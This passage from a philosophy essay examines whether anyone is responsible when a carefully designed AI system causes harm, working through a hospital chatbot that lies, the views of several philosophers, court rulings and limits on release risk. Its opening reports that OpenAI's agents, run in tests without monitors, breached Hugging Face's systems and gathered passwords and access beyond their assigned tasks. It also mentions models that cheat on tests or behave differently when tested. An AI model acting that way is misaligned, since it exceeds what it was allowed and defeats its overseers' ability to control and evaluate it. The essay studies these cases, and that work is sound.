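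OpenAI evidently had a good deal of control that it did not use in these tests. It had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them. Monitoring alone would not have made the models any less capable, so the need to measure their capabilities does not explain why nobody was watching. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after improving the monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the ones it had in July might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding the models in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

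#### Who answered for it

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." In August OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its weak handling of early warnings had contributed. It paused some of its training and began to require monitoring for tests of this kind. OpenAI has partly answered for the break-in by explaining it and admitting faults, although its August summary doesn't name anyone who was to blame.

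Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* still predicts questions about legal liability. Even without malice, OpenAI could have been reckless or negligent. Although Woodward insisted that the agents did as they were told, he thought that letting them get so far was "probably slightly reckless."

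In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. In another case, an outside company, Irregular, was testing OpenAI's models against a fictional target. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the target's name happened to match a real web address, OpenAI explains. Such a coincidence is almost impossible to predict, but any developer can now foresee that a model instructed to attack something may attack the wrong target.

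### Which premises of the gap argument still hold

Matthias's premise that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns in use is no longer plausible for a chatbot with fixed weights on its developer's own servers. The developer can test it, monitor it, change its instructions and withdraw it. The premise is more plausible for agents that work for a long time, save notes and read each other's messages, because their behavior can drift from what the developer tested. Even for these agents, the Hugging Face case suggests that monitoring can restore much of the developer's control. The premise is most plausible for models with published weights, whose developers can neither monitor nor recall them. Those developers still control the decision to publish, and they know beforehand that they can't reverse it.

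Foresight depends instead on how specific the prediction is. Nobody can predict the exact sentence a chatbot will produce, just as nobody could predict exactly what the elevator in the 2004 example would do. But developers now have published evidence that AI systems make false statements and cheat on tests, and that bad conduct can spread from one task to another, so designers can no longer say they had no reason to look for these kinds of behavior.

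Sparrow excuses designers on the ground that the machine acts on ends of its own, and that premise has gained some support. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that aim, but OpenAI had trained them to seek high scores, and they adopted the aim while seeking high scores on a test. This is still some way from an agent that chooses its ends by reasoning from its own experience. However independent the agents were, people had decided to run the tests without monitors.

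The gap argument is strongest when a new kind of misbehavior escapes careful testing, as the effect of training on flawed code did in early 2025. There will probably be other cases, since developers still can't fully explain what their models have learned, and a model that detects a test may not show the problem during it. The first developer to encounter such a problem may have a complete excuse if she tested widely, used the available tools and monitored the system after release.

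## Who is responsible when every designer took due care?

Suppose the designers of the hospital's system did everything one could reasonably ask, and the system lied to Ruth anyway. Then none of them is at fault. Several philosophers argue that someone is still responsible, but they mean different things by "responsible." Matthias and Sparrow looked for someone others could fairly blame, and Sparrow also wanted someone they could punish. A person can owe Ruth an explanation without being someone others could fairly blame or punish.

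### Tigard's denial of the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology has not created a responsibility gap. On this view, moral responsibility is "a dynamic and flexible process" that can accommodate new kinds of machine. Tigard rejects the assumption, shared by writers who want to halt or scale back AI because of the gap and those who want to bridge it, that the gap exists.

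This reflects an older dispute about whether a person must be responsible before it is right to hold her responsible. Most people would say that she must, by having had control and knowledge. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson argued instead that our practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment, determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard on Strawson's side and Sparrow on the other. Sparrow looks for someone with the capacities that responsibility requires and finds nobody. Tigard looks at the many ways people respond to a harm, including demanding reasons and assigning blame, and concludes that there is no single gap. Ruth, for example, might have no cause to resent the engineers but still have good reason to ask them what they did.

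Practices can be mistaken, though. Toddlers would not deserve blame even if most people began to blame them. Strawson's followers usually answer, as Oimann and Tollon explain, that a reaction must be fitting and not merely common. That seems right, but it means the old conditions still matter. Resentment toward a careful engineer would be unfitting, and the natural explanation is that nobody could expect her to foresee or prevent the lie. So even if Strawson is right about what comes first, careful designers are still not to blame. Tigard's approach adds that blame is only one of the things Ruth might want from them.

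In a companion paper, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard argues that people might also hold AI systems responsible. Tigard adds in a note that this "admittedly will deviate from the robust sorts of responsibility" that people ascribe to one another. The hospital could respond to the lie by retraining its system, for instance, but Sparrow would not count that as punishment.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

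Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept more of Sparrow's argument, including his reasons for excusing the programmers and the machine. But they think he overlooked the possibility that a president or general could accept, as a condition of taking office, the blame or praise for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the leader accepts it without knowing how much she will have to answer for.

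Sparrow had rejected simply declaring an officer responsible, since the officer could not control the weapon's decisions. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the arrangement is fair if the officer herself accepts responsibility, knowing what the weapons might do and free to refuse. They compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that scapegoats are chosen arbitrarily and have not agreed to the role.

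The arrangement would also affect what people do before anything goes wrong. A general who will take the blame for a massacre has a strong reason to test the weapons thoroughly. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that if nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy the weapons. A cynic might expect a new volunteer after each disaster, but they answer that people learn from disasters, so fewer would sign. That may be too hopeful, since ambitious people often accept high office despite risks that seem remote.

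At the hospital, the medical director could sign such a check before the system's release. Ruth would then know whom to confront about the lie, but it is less clear that the director would deserve her anger. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his burglary, even if a court accepts her offer. To blame someone is partly to judge that she did wrong, and her agreeing to take the blame does not make that judgment true.

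Champagne and Tonkens anticipate a version of this objection. They say it assumes that a person is responsible for an act only if she caused it or has some similar link to it, and they think it might be wise to drop this assumption for automated war. An agreement can make it fair to fine or dismiss the director, much as someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults. But the friend's default doesn't mean that the guarantor broke her word to the bank, and the director's agreement likewise leaves open whether the director did anything wrong.

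A defender could add that the director, unlike the mother, decides whether to use the system at all. That is true, but any blame then depends on how she made that decision. If she approved the system carelessly, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If she took due care, signing exposes her to penalties without making her blameworthy. Signing can still affect blame indirectly, because it may commit her to overseeing the system, and she could then fail in that duty.

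### Taking responsibility afterwards

Someone could also take responsibility after the harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, recounts David Enoch's view that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should make himself responsible by an act of will. Kiener has applied the same idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that people in a suitable position can become responsible for the harm just by declaring that they are. Tigard similarly thinks that in medicine, the doctors in charge should often take the blame for errors, and even for unavoidable harms.

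The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Promises partly answer this, because someone who promises to help a friend move house creates an obligation just by speaking. In the same way, a doctor who tells Ruth "I will answer for the system" takes on a duty to explain, apologize and put things right. But her declaration does not make her blameworthy, because blame would require a past fault, and a declaration cannot create one.

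Careful designers also have something to answer for under Trystan Goetze's idea of "moral entanglement". Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, classify it as vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for what another has done. For example, a father might apologize to a neighbor for a window his daughter broke. Even if he supervised her well and the neighbor would be unreasonable to blame him, it would be odd for him to treat the window as no concern of his.

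### Strict answerability

The truck driver would behave badly if he told himself that the child's death had nothing to do with him. Kiener now concludes from this that the driver is responsible before he declares anything. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability," borrowing the word "strict" from law. Showing that she took care would not help her under strict liability, but someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame that way.

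Anyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the driver owes the child's parents an answer. The answer may be only that he did his best and failed. Even if the parents already know that he drove carefully, Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear it from him. He can explain why he acted as he did, while an eyewitness could only tell them what happened.

Most philosophers who write about answerability would disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener relies on John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and did not, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologize. The driver had reason to keep the child safe. Since he no longer can,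 he should do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents and assuring them that he took their child's safety seriously.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. Ordinary kindness toward people in grief would not explain why the parents can demand an answer from the driver in particular, since any passer-by owes them kindness too.

Many people meet the two conditions when AI causes harm. The engineers who trained the hospital's system, the colleagues who tested it and the manager who bought it all contributed to the lie, and all presumably had a duty to guard against false statements to patients. Kiener also denies that each person is less responsible when more people are involved.

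In one of the paper's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up on clear roads, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tires that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software and the tires together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, although the one who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. If Carol's only mistake was instead in a backup system that never activated, she contributed nothing to the crash and has nothing to answer for, even if the backup would have caused the same crash a moment later.

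So Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, which is a problem of its own. Ruth cannot question everyone who worked on the system, but picking one of them would be arbitrary and unfair. An engineer can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility, because Ruth can then hold him answerable without treating him unjustly. The contractor could also appoint someone to answer, but that person would have to know why her colleagues made their choices, or she could tell Ruth no more than an eyewitness could.

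Strict answerability gives Ruth an explanation, an acknowledgment and perhaps an apology, but no one to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. Nobody is responsible for the motion of the planets, for example, yet nobody complains of a gap there. Once people reliably answer for harms, blame may be needed only if their answers reveal a fault.

Some people would still want someone punished even if every designer took due care. Oimann and Tollon describe John Danaher's argument that humans are "innate retributivists," who want to punish someone for a harm, and that AI may leave this desire without a proper target. Steven Kraaijeveld answers that such feelings cannot justify blaming anyone. He is surely right about designers who took due care, because wanting to punish someone is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment.

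Strict answerability might partly satisfy Sparrow, because it would do much to give the relatives of people killed in war the answers he thinks they are owed. But he also requires a fitting target for punishment, and an officer who took due care is not one.

### Many hands and collective responsibility

When many people are involved, the responsibility gap may just be the old problem of many hands. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* also finds this problem in climate change and medical negligence. Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap always reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible agents.

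Who is responsible depends on what kind of agent an AI system is, and Llorca Albareda distinguishes three possibilities in a 2024 extended abstract. If the system is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should understand it as part of a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent that cannot be responsible, or is not a moral agent at all, the problem is one of many hands. AI would still add something new, because people become responsible for things like huge databases and training criteria, and because the systems are so numerous and widespread.

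A responsibility gap reduces to the problem of many hands only if there is some responsibility to distribute. There was when the ferry capsized in 1987, but there may be none if everyone took due care. Suppose a lone programmer designs, trains, tests and releases a small advice system as carefully as anyone could ask, and it lies to a patient. We can still ask whether anyone is responsible, even though only one person was involved. Many hands do make the practical problem worse, because an outsider like Ruth cannot easily tell whether everyone took due care.

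A group can sometimes be at fault even if none of its members is. Suppose the contractor's data team knows that the training conversations include receptionists who tell patients white lies to comfort them. The testing team knows that none of its questions concern patients' friends. Each team works carefully but doesn't know what the other knows. Their manager may not be at fault for failing to bring them together, if she followed normal industry practice. The company still had all the information it needed to expect lies like the one to Ruth, and it could have organized itself to use that information. OpenAI was in a similar position before the break-in at Hugging Face.

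This is blame in the ordinary sense, so it fills part of the gap that Matthias described, but only where the group as a whole failed to take due care. If the two teams had shared what they knew and still had no reason to expect the lie, the company would have the same excuse as its employees.

Sparrow could also object that a company cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Champagne and Tonkens share this view of companies. They argue that fines work only because they hurt people with a stake in the company, who may include shareholders and junior staff who had no part in the decision.

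### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to settle the matter with mathematics. They set out to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility among the members. In their model each member, human or artificial, receives a share between 0 and 1, and the shares must satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a member has a share only if its action affected the outcome.
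- Foreseeability: a member's share is no larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given the member's action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Each member of a loop influences the next, and the last influences the first. A nurse and an advice system form a loop of two if she adjusts to its advice and it adjusts to her corrections. If officials review an AI system's drafts but the system does not react to what the officials do, there is no loop, and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the system is.

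Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Let *a* be the lowest result among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee an outcome that emerges from the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*, because every prediction has to pass through an agent that is at least this hard to predict. (This is doubtful for a system that is the only AI agent in its loop, since it has no other such agent to predict.)

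The rest is arithmetic. By the foreseeability axiom, no share is above 1 − *a*. By the attributability axiom, only the *n* members of the loop can have shares, so the total is at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is out of reach when

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*,

where *n* is the size of the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents.

For the nurse and the advice system, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the system's autonomy is 0.6, neither of them can have a share above 0.4, so at least 0.2 of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In a loop of four, the threshold rises to 0.75. An autonomy of 0.6 then need not leave a gap, because four shares of up to 0.4 can add up to 1. At 0.8, each share is at most 0.2, so at least 0.2 is again left over.

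Responsibility becomes easier to assign as the loop grows, because every new member, human or machine, brings another allowance of foresight. This is odd, since involving many people usually makes responsibility harder to assign. In the loop of two, the nurse's share can never exceed 1 − *a*, so the rest has to go to the system. If only people can be responsible, the threshold for this loop falls from 0.5 to 0, and any autonomy at all leaves some responsibility unassigned.

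The impossibility proof does not use the non-vacuity axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but this requires assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. Their argument about loops doesn't establish that assumption, because it gives only an upper limit on foresight. They also ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they acknowledge tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real organizations.

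The foreseeability axiom builds in Matthias's premise that people are responsible only for what they can predict. It gives strange results even for ordinary negligence. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and does. The axiom would limit his share of the responsibility to a thousandth, but most people would hold him fully responsible.

The limit also depends on how one describes the outcome. Under it, the hospital's designers can bear almost no responsibility for a lie to Ruth in one particular conversation, but nearly full responsibility for a lie to some patient that month.

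The calculation may leave out designers. The proof assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcomes, so people outside it have no share of responsibility for them. Yet an engineer who trained the advice system and then left the company has shaped all the advice it gives the nurse.

The completeness axiom rules out blameless accidents, because it requires someone to be responsible for every type of outcome. When the sun blinds a careful driver and she hits a cyclist, the shares of responsibility must still add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by arguing that unassigned responsibility leaves a void in governance. Such a void is a good reason to decide who will pay and who will prevent the next accident, but it does not show that somebody deserves blame for this one. Kiener's view also conflicts with the axiom, because if Carol and Dan are each fully responsible for the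 crash, their shares add up to 2.

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider relaxing these demands. If people need to assign only half of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of two rises to 0.75. The threshold disappears if the attributability axiom requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. The theorem therefore gives no reason to deny that a company can be responsible. It also doesn't establish a gap in blame, since anyone who accepts blameless accidents can reject completeness, and anyone who thinks the drunk driver is fully responsible can reject the limit on foreseeability.

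### What courts can decide

Courts can make someone pay without resolving any of this. Hilbert collects four American cases in which judges refused to let technology companies avoid responsibility, each on a different legal ground:

- In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a judge ruled that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, does not protect design choices such as beauty filters.
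- In *Anderson v. TikTok*, an appeals court held that an algorithm's selection of content is the platform's own expression, so Section 230 does not apply. Federal appeals courts are divided on the question.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed a teenager's suicide, a judge treated a chatbot as a product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as speech.
- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge allowed a claim about automated screening of job applicants to go ahead under agency law, which covers what one party does on another's behalf.

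The jury in *K.G.M.* awarded damages and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud," so that was not a case in which everyone took due care. The other three rulings came before any trial and allowed the claims to proceed without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. That argument is close to Sparrow's reason for excusing programmers. Defendants may still present evidence that they could not have foreseen the harm, which is closer to Matthias's reason.

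The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, although a court can presume this if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The directive still might not help Ruth, because it covers psychological harm only if that harm is medically recognized, and several lonely weeks may not qualify.

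A compensation fund can pay people without finding anyone at fault. Hilbert suggests the American vaccine fund as one model. It collects a tax on every dose, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury. If AI companies paid into a similar fund, Ruth could receive money without proving what anyone at the contractor did. But she would not learn from the payment whether someone had wronged her, or why the system said that her friends had gone.

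## Can a constraint bind designers who would not be to blame for its breach?

Suppose the gap in the hospital case is real, so that the designers took due care, their company knew nothing they did not, and nobody is to blame for the lie to Ruth. The argument about designers then moves from blame to duty in its second step, which is that a rule can bind only those who could be responsible for breaking it. If that is right, the designers had no duty that the lie could breach.

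### Excuses and duties

A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the vial has a complete excuse. She needs an excuse only because she had a duty to give him the right drug. Nobody needs an excuse for wearing a blue shirt, because there is no duty not to wear one. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025) makes a parallel point about justification, which an act needs only if there is some reason not to perform it.

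Kelly (2013), in *What Is an Excuse?*, separates the judgment that an act is wrong from the judgment that the person is to blame for it. Someone who acts wrongly but has an excuse is not to blame. So the blameless designers may have broken no rule, or they may have broken one and have an excuse.

It matters which, because an excused wrong still leaves something to do. The nurse should tell the patient what happened, watch him for side effects and apologize, whereas a visitor who merely saw the injection has none of these duties. The philosopher Dr Sliwa, whose work the University of Cambridge describes, similarly holds that excuses can reduce blame but "don't get us off the hook completely." (Sliwa's examples are tiredness and stress, which are weaker excuses than the nurse's.)

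The second step seems plausible partly because "could be responsible" is ambiguous. It might mean that a rule binds only those who can be to blame for breaking it in some circumstances. That is reasonable, and it explains why moral rules don't bind elevators. But designers easily qualify, since they can be to blame for a system's lies if they release it carelessly. Or it might mean that a rule binds a person on a given occasion only if she would be to blame for breaking it on that occasion. This would exempt the designers, but it would also mean that the nurse had no duty to give the right drug. It would also have the odd result that only careless designers have the duty, since careful ones would not be to blame for a breach. The argument needs this second meaning, but I think most of its appeal comes from the first.

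### Whether a duty must guide choice

Some philosophers doubt that blameless wrongdoing is as common as the nurse's case suggests. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, argues that ignorance, duress and compulsion bear directly on whether an act was permissible, not only on whether the person was at fault. On this view, a nurse who reasonably trusted a label may have done nothing impermissible. *Excuse, justification and collapse* raises the more general worry that any excuse can be recast as a justification, and offers little hope of answering it within morality without relying on a particular theory of what makes acts wrong. If the worry is sound, a good enough excuse for the designers would show that they acted permissibly.

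This rests on the reasonable thought that a moral rule should help people decide what to do. On the day of release, the designers could approve the system, delay it for more tests or cancel it. They could not choose to approve it and have it tell Ruth the truth, because they had no idea this conversation would happen. A rule about whether the lie occurs therefore seems to concern something they could not choose.

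The designers could, however, have prevented the breach by canceling the system. So designers can obey the rule, but one who wanted to be certain of obeying it could never release a system that talks. This is a serious objection to how much the rule demands, but it does not prove that nobody could follow it.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, distinguishes objective from subjective reasons. In his example, Chris is about to leave his office for the restroom down the hall when, improbably, a hungry bear is in the hallway. Chris has an objective reason to stay in his office, because he would avoid the hallway if he knew about the bear. But he has no subjective reason to stay, since nothing he knows counts against going. Similarly, the designers had an objective reason to hold back the version of the system that would lie to Ruth, but nothing they knew singled it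 out.

An objective duty can explain why the designers owe Ruth a correction and an apology, but it cannot guide them before release. They also need a rule they can follow on the evidence they have. If they follow it, they will usually be blameless, but that doesn't mean the rule never bound them. A driver who keeps to the speed limit is blameless because she obeyed a rule that applied to her. The second step of the argument is therefore false if it concerns objective duties. If it concerns rules that guide choice, it gives no reason to exempt careful designers. This does not settle what such a rule would require.

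### Three rules for designers

"Do not lie" has no obvious translation for people who build a system that talks. At least three are worth considering:

- The outcome rule: let no system of yours lie.
- The design rule: do not build in a disposition to lie (a tendency to lie in certain circumstances).
- The release rule: do not release a system whose risk of lying exceeds a limit.

The designers broke the outcome rule when their system lied to Ruth, and they would have broken it however well they had tested the system. In this respect the outcome rule is stricter than "do not lie," the rule it translates. A receptionist who passes on a false message in good faith has not lied, so an honest person can be fairly sure of never breaking that rule, but nobody who runs a system through a million conversations a month can be sure of keeping the outcome rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's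 *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that even believers in absolute constraints cannot plausibly forbid every act that might breach one. Driving a friend to the airport, for example, is permissible even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian.

The design rule is much easier to follow. The hospital's designers did not want lies and wrote nothing that called for them, so they complied with it, but Ruth heard the lie anyway. The rule does not cover dispositions that emerge in training and that nobody intended.

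Huemer discusses the doctrine of double effect, a rule about war that has a similar attraction. In its absolute form, it forbids intentionally harming innocent people but sometimes allows harm that one foresees but does not intend. A pilot may not know whether his bombs will hit civilians, but he seems able to know that he does not intend them to. Another pilot might bomb a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, then say he was indifferent to whether the people below were innocent, since killing soldiers would have frightened the enemy just as well. Huemer thinks this defense must fail, because the pilot intentionally killed people he had good reason to believe were innocent.

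Designers could try the same defense. If their scoring program gave high marks to reassuring answers, they could say that they wanted reassurance and that their plan did not depend on the answers being true. This excuse would be no better than the pilot's if they had good reason to believe they were rewarding falsehoods. So the design rule should also cover designers who have good reason to believe that their training rewards lies. But that makes it a rule about risk, and someone has to say how likely it must be that the training rewards lies before the rule applies.

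### Setting a limit

The release rule addresses risk explicitly. Huemer sees three options for an absolutist (someone who holds that a constraint has no exceptions) when an act might breach the constraint. The absolutist can forbid the act if there is any chance of a breach, which would rule out nearly everything. Forbidding it only if a breach is certain would make the constraint almost useless, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to forbid the act when the probability of a breach passes some threshold between these extremes.

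Any particular threshold can look arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why it should be fine to do something with a 27% chance of breaking a promise but forbidden at 28%. He then tries to derive a threshold from a weak principle of rational choice. In his example, someone has a ticket to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, seeing the game without having promised anything, painting without having promised anything, and breaking a promise.

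If it is at least 50% likely that he promised, then for every result on this scale, painting gives him at least as good a chance as the game of doing that well or better, and for some results it gives him a better chance. Any reason to choose the game is then at least as strong a reason to paint, so he ought to paint. Below 50% the argument no longer works, because the game gives him a better chance of a result at least as good as a pleasant and innocent afternoon.

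A limit of 50% would be absurd for the hospital, since it would allow a system that lied in 49% of its conversations. Tarsney presents 50% as a minimum requirement, and accepts that a judge should worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The hospital's limit must have another basis, presumably what patients gain and what further precautions would cost. We can assume a limit of one in a thousand.

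"Risk" can mean the system's true rate of lying or the rate that the evidence supports. If the rule concerns the true rate, designers can break it blamelessly. With a stricter limit of one in 100,000, a system that lied three times as often as the limit allows would still pass a test of 10,000 conversations about 74% of the time. If the rule concerns only the evidence, designers might be tempted to collect little of it, so they also need a duty to test. Holly Smith argues that theories that tie duty to a person's own perspective cannot explain why people must inform themselves before an important choice. Swenson defends such theories against her objection in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*.

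### One conversation or a month

Even a designer who knew the true rate would have to decide whether the limit applies to each conversation or to many taken together. Suppose the system lies at random in one conversation in a million. The risk in each conversation is then a thousand times lower than the limit of one in a thousand, but over a month with a million conversations, the chance of at least one lie is about 63%.

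| What the limit applies to | Conversations | Chance of at least one lie | Within one in a thousand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.0001% | Yes |
| One patient's treatment | 40 | 0.004% | Yes |
| The whole hospital for a day | About 33,000 | 3.3% | No |
| The whole hospital for a month | 1,000,000 | 63% | No |

The total risk passes one in a thousand after about 1,000 conversations, or about 43 minutes after release. To keep the risk within the limit for a month, the system could lie no more than about once in a billion conversations. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion test conversations without a lie, or 250 years of the hospital's traffic.

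In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) use this kind of problem to argue against absolute rules. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. Someone with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Her moral theory requires her to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but absolutely forbids shooting one who is unaware of the danger. She does not know whether either skier is trying to kill people.

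Suppose she may shoot if the chance that she is killing an innocent skier is below 10%, and the chance is 8% for each of the two skiers, independently. Then she may shoot the first, and she may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so it seems she may not shoot both.

One could reply that she should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then imagine that she is skilled enough to hit both skiers with a single bullet. That would be one act with a 15% risk, and it is hard to believe that she is permitted to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

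Tarsney still thinks judging each choice separately is the least bad option for an absolutist. A constraint against lying forbids someone to lie now even if doing so would prevent them from telling five equally bad lies later, which suggests that constraints apply to the choice at hand and not to a total across choices. If the rifle's owner can shoot either skier alone, she makes two choices even if she carries them out with one bullet. But if the only shot available would hit both, she has one choice, and the limit forbids the shot. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

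The hospital's designers are like someone who has only that last shot. They cannot approve the system for one conversation and withhold it from the next unless they know which conversations are dangerous. By Tarsney's reasoning, the release is a single choice with a 63% risk, and the rule forbids it. A thousand receptionists who together told as many lies would each stay within the limit, because each would decide separately what to say. The contractor could also get around the rule by reapproving its system every forty minutes, although patients would hear just as many lies.

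In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends theories with constraints against objections of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his approach gives constraints priority over other considerations but ignores very small probabilities of breaching them. This does not solve the hospital's problem, because a risk small enough to ignore in one conversation becomes far too large to ignore over a month of them.

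### What each patient could object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that a threshold can work if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The limit then applies to each person's risk, not to the total. Each of the two skiers has an 8% chance of being wrongly shot whether or not the other is on the mountain, so the other's presence gives neither a stronger objection. The number of bullets makes no difference either.

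This approach fits the hospital case well. If Ruth has forty conversations during her treatment, her risk of hearing a lie is 0.004%, far below the limit, however many other patients the hospital has. The approach also explains why the release should count as permissible even though someone will probably hear a lie soon.

Huemer accepts that this is some progress but finds two problems. The first is that the same person can face several risks, so the puzzle about the skiers arises again for a patient who talks to the system more than a thousand times. The second, more troubling problem is that a limit of 10% would forbid a soldier from ending a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother if there was a 10.1% chance that the brother was an innocent noncombatant. Yet it would allow him to have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because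 each inhabitant's risk would be only 10%.

A less dramatic version could easily arise in software. Suppose the designers have time to fix only one of two faults. The first gives a single patient with an unusual medical record a 1 in 900 chance of hearing a lie. The second gives each of 100,000 patients a 1 in 1,100 chance. The limit for each patient requires the designers to fix the first fault and lets them leave the second, which will cause about ninety lies. No sensible person would make that choice, so the designers also have to consider the total number of lies.

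The patients' answer may also depend on when they are asked. Before release, each of them might reasonably accept a tiny risk of hearing a lie in return for useful advice. Afterward, Ruth has actually heard one, and the small benefits to everyone else may not seem a good reason for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists, who judge moral rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, disagree about which point of view matters. Designers can consult only the earlier one, because nobody yet knows who will be unlucky, so it is important that the patients who bear the risk are also the ones who benefit.

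### The designer's point of view

The dispute over the skiers concerns one person's choices. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma asks whether to judge an artificial agent's decisions from the viewpoint of its users and the workers it replaces, who face one case at a time, or from that of designers and regulators, who decide many cases at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise will save nobody. Many people in charge of a single rescue would choose to save one for certain, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who has to settle a hundred such cases in the same way would save 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue and 150 on average by always gambling, with less than a half-percent chance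 of saving fewer than 100. So from the designer's point of view, caution in each case looks like a mistake.

Thoma writes about how cautious machines should be, but the choice of viewpoint matters in the same way for constraints. A nurse who considers one conversation sees a one-in-a-million risk of a lie. The designers' decision covers twelve million conversations a year, in which they should expect about twelve lies. The release rule applies to designers, so it seems right to judge it by what they decide. Thoma notes the drawback that the machine will then make some choices that the people who work alongside it would not have made.

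If the designers must consider the total risk, the limit cannot be on the chance that anyone ever hears a lie. Huemer shows that a similar limit on the chance of any wrongful conviction would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if a court convicted only defendants whose chance of being innocent was a thousandth of the permitted risk, millions of trials would almost certainly lead to some wrongful convictions.

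A limit that depends on the benefits works better. Portmore describes a constraint on risking murder that permits a 50% chance of killing an innocent bystander only if the act saves at least 500 lives, a 10% chance only if it saves at least 100, and so on. The hospital could similarly require that, for every lie the designers should expect, the system spare at least a thousand patients a comparable harm, such as missing an appointment they needed. At one lie in a million conversations, the system would have to help a thousand patients in this way each month. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of conversations, so the result is the same whether the system is assessed over an hour or a year, and approving it every forty minutes would make no difference.

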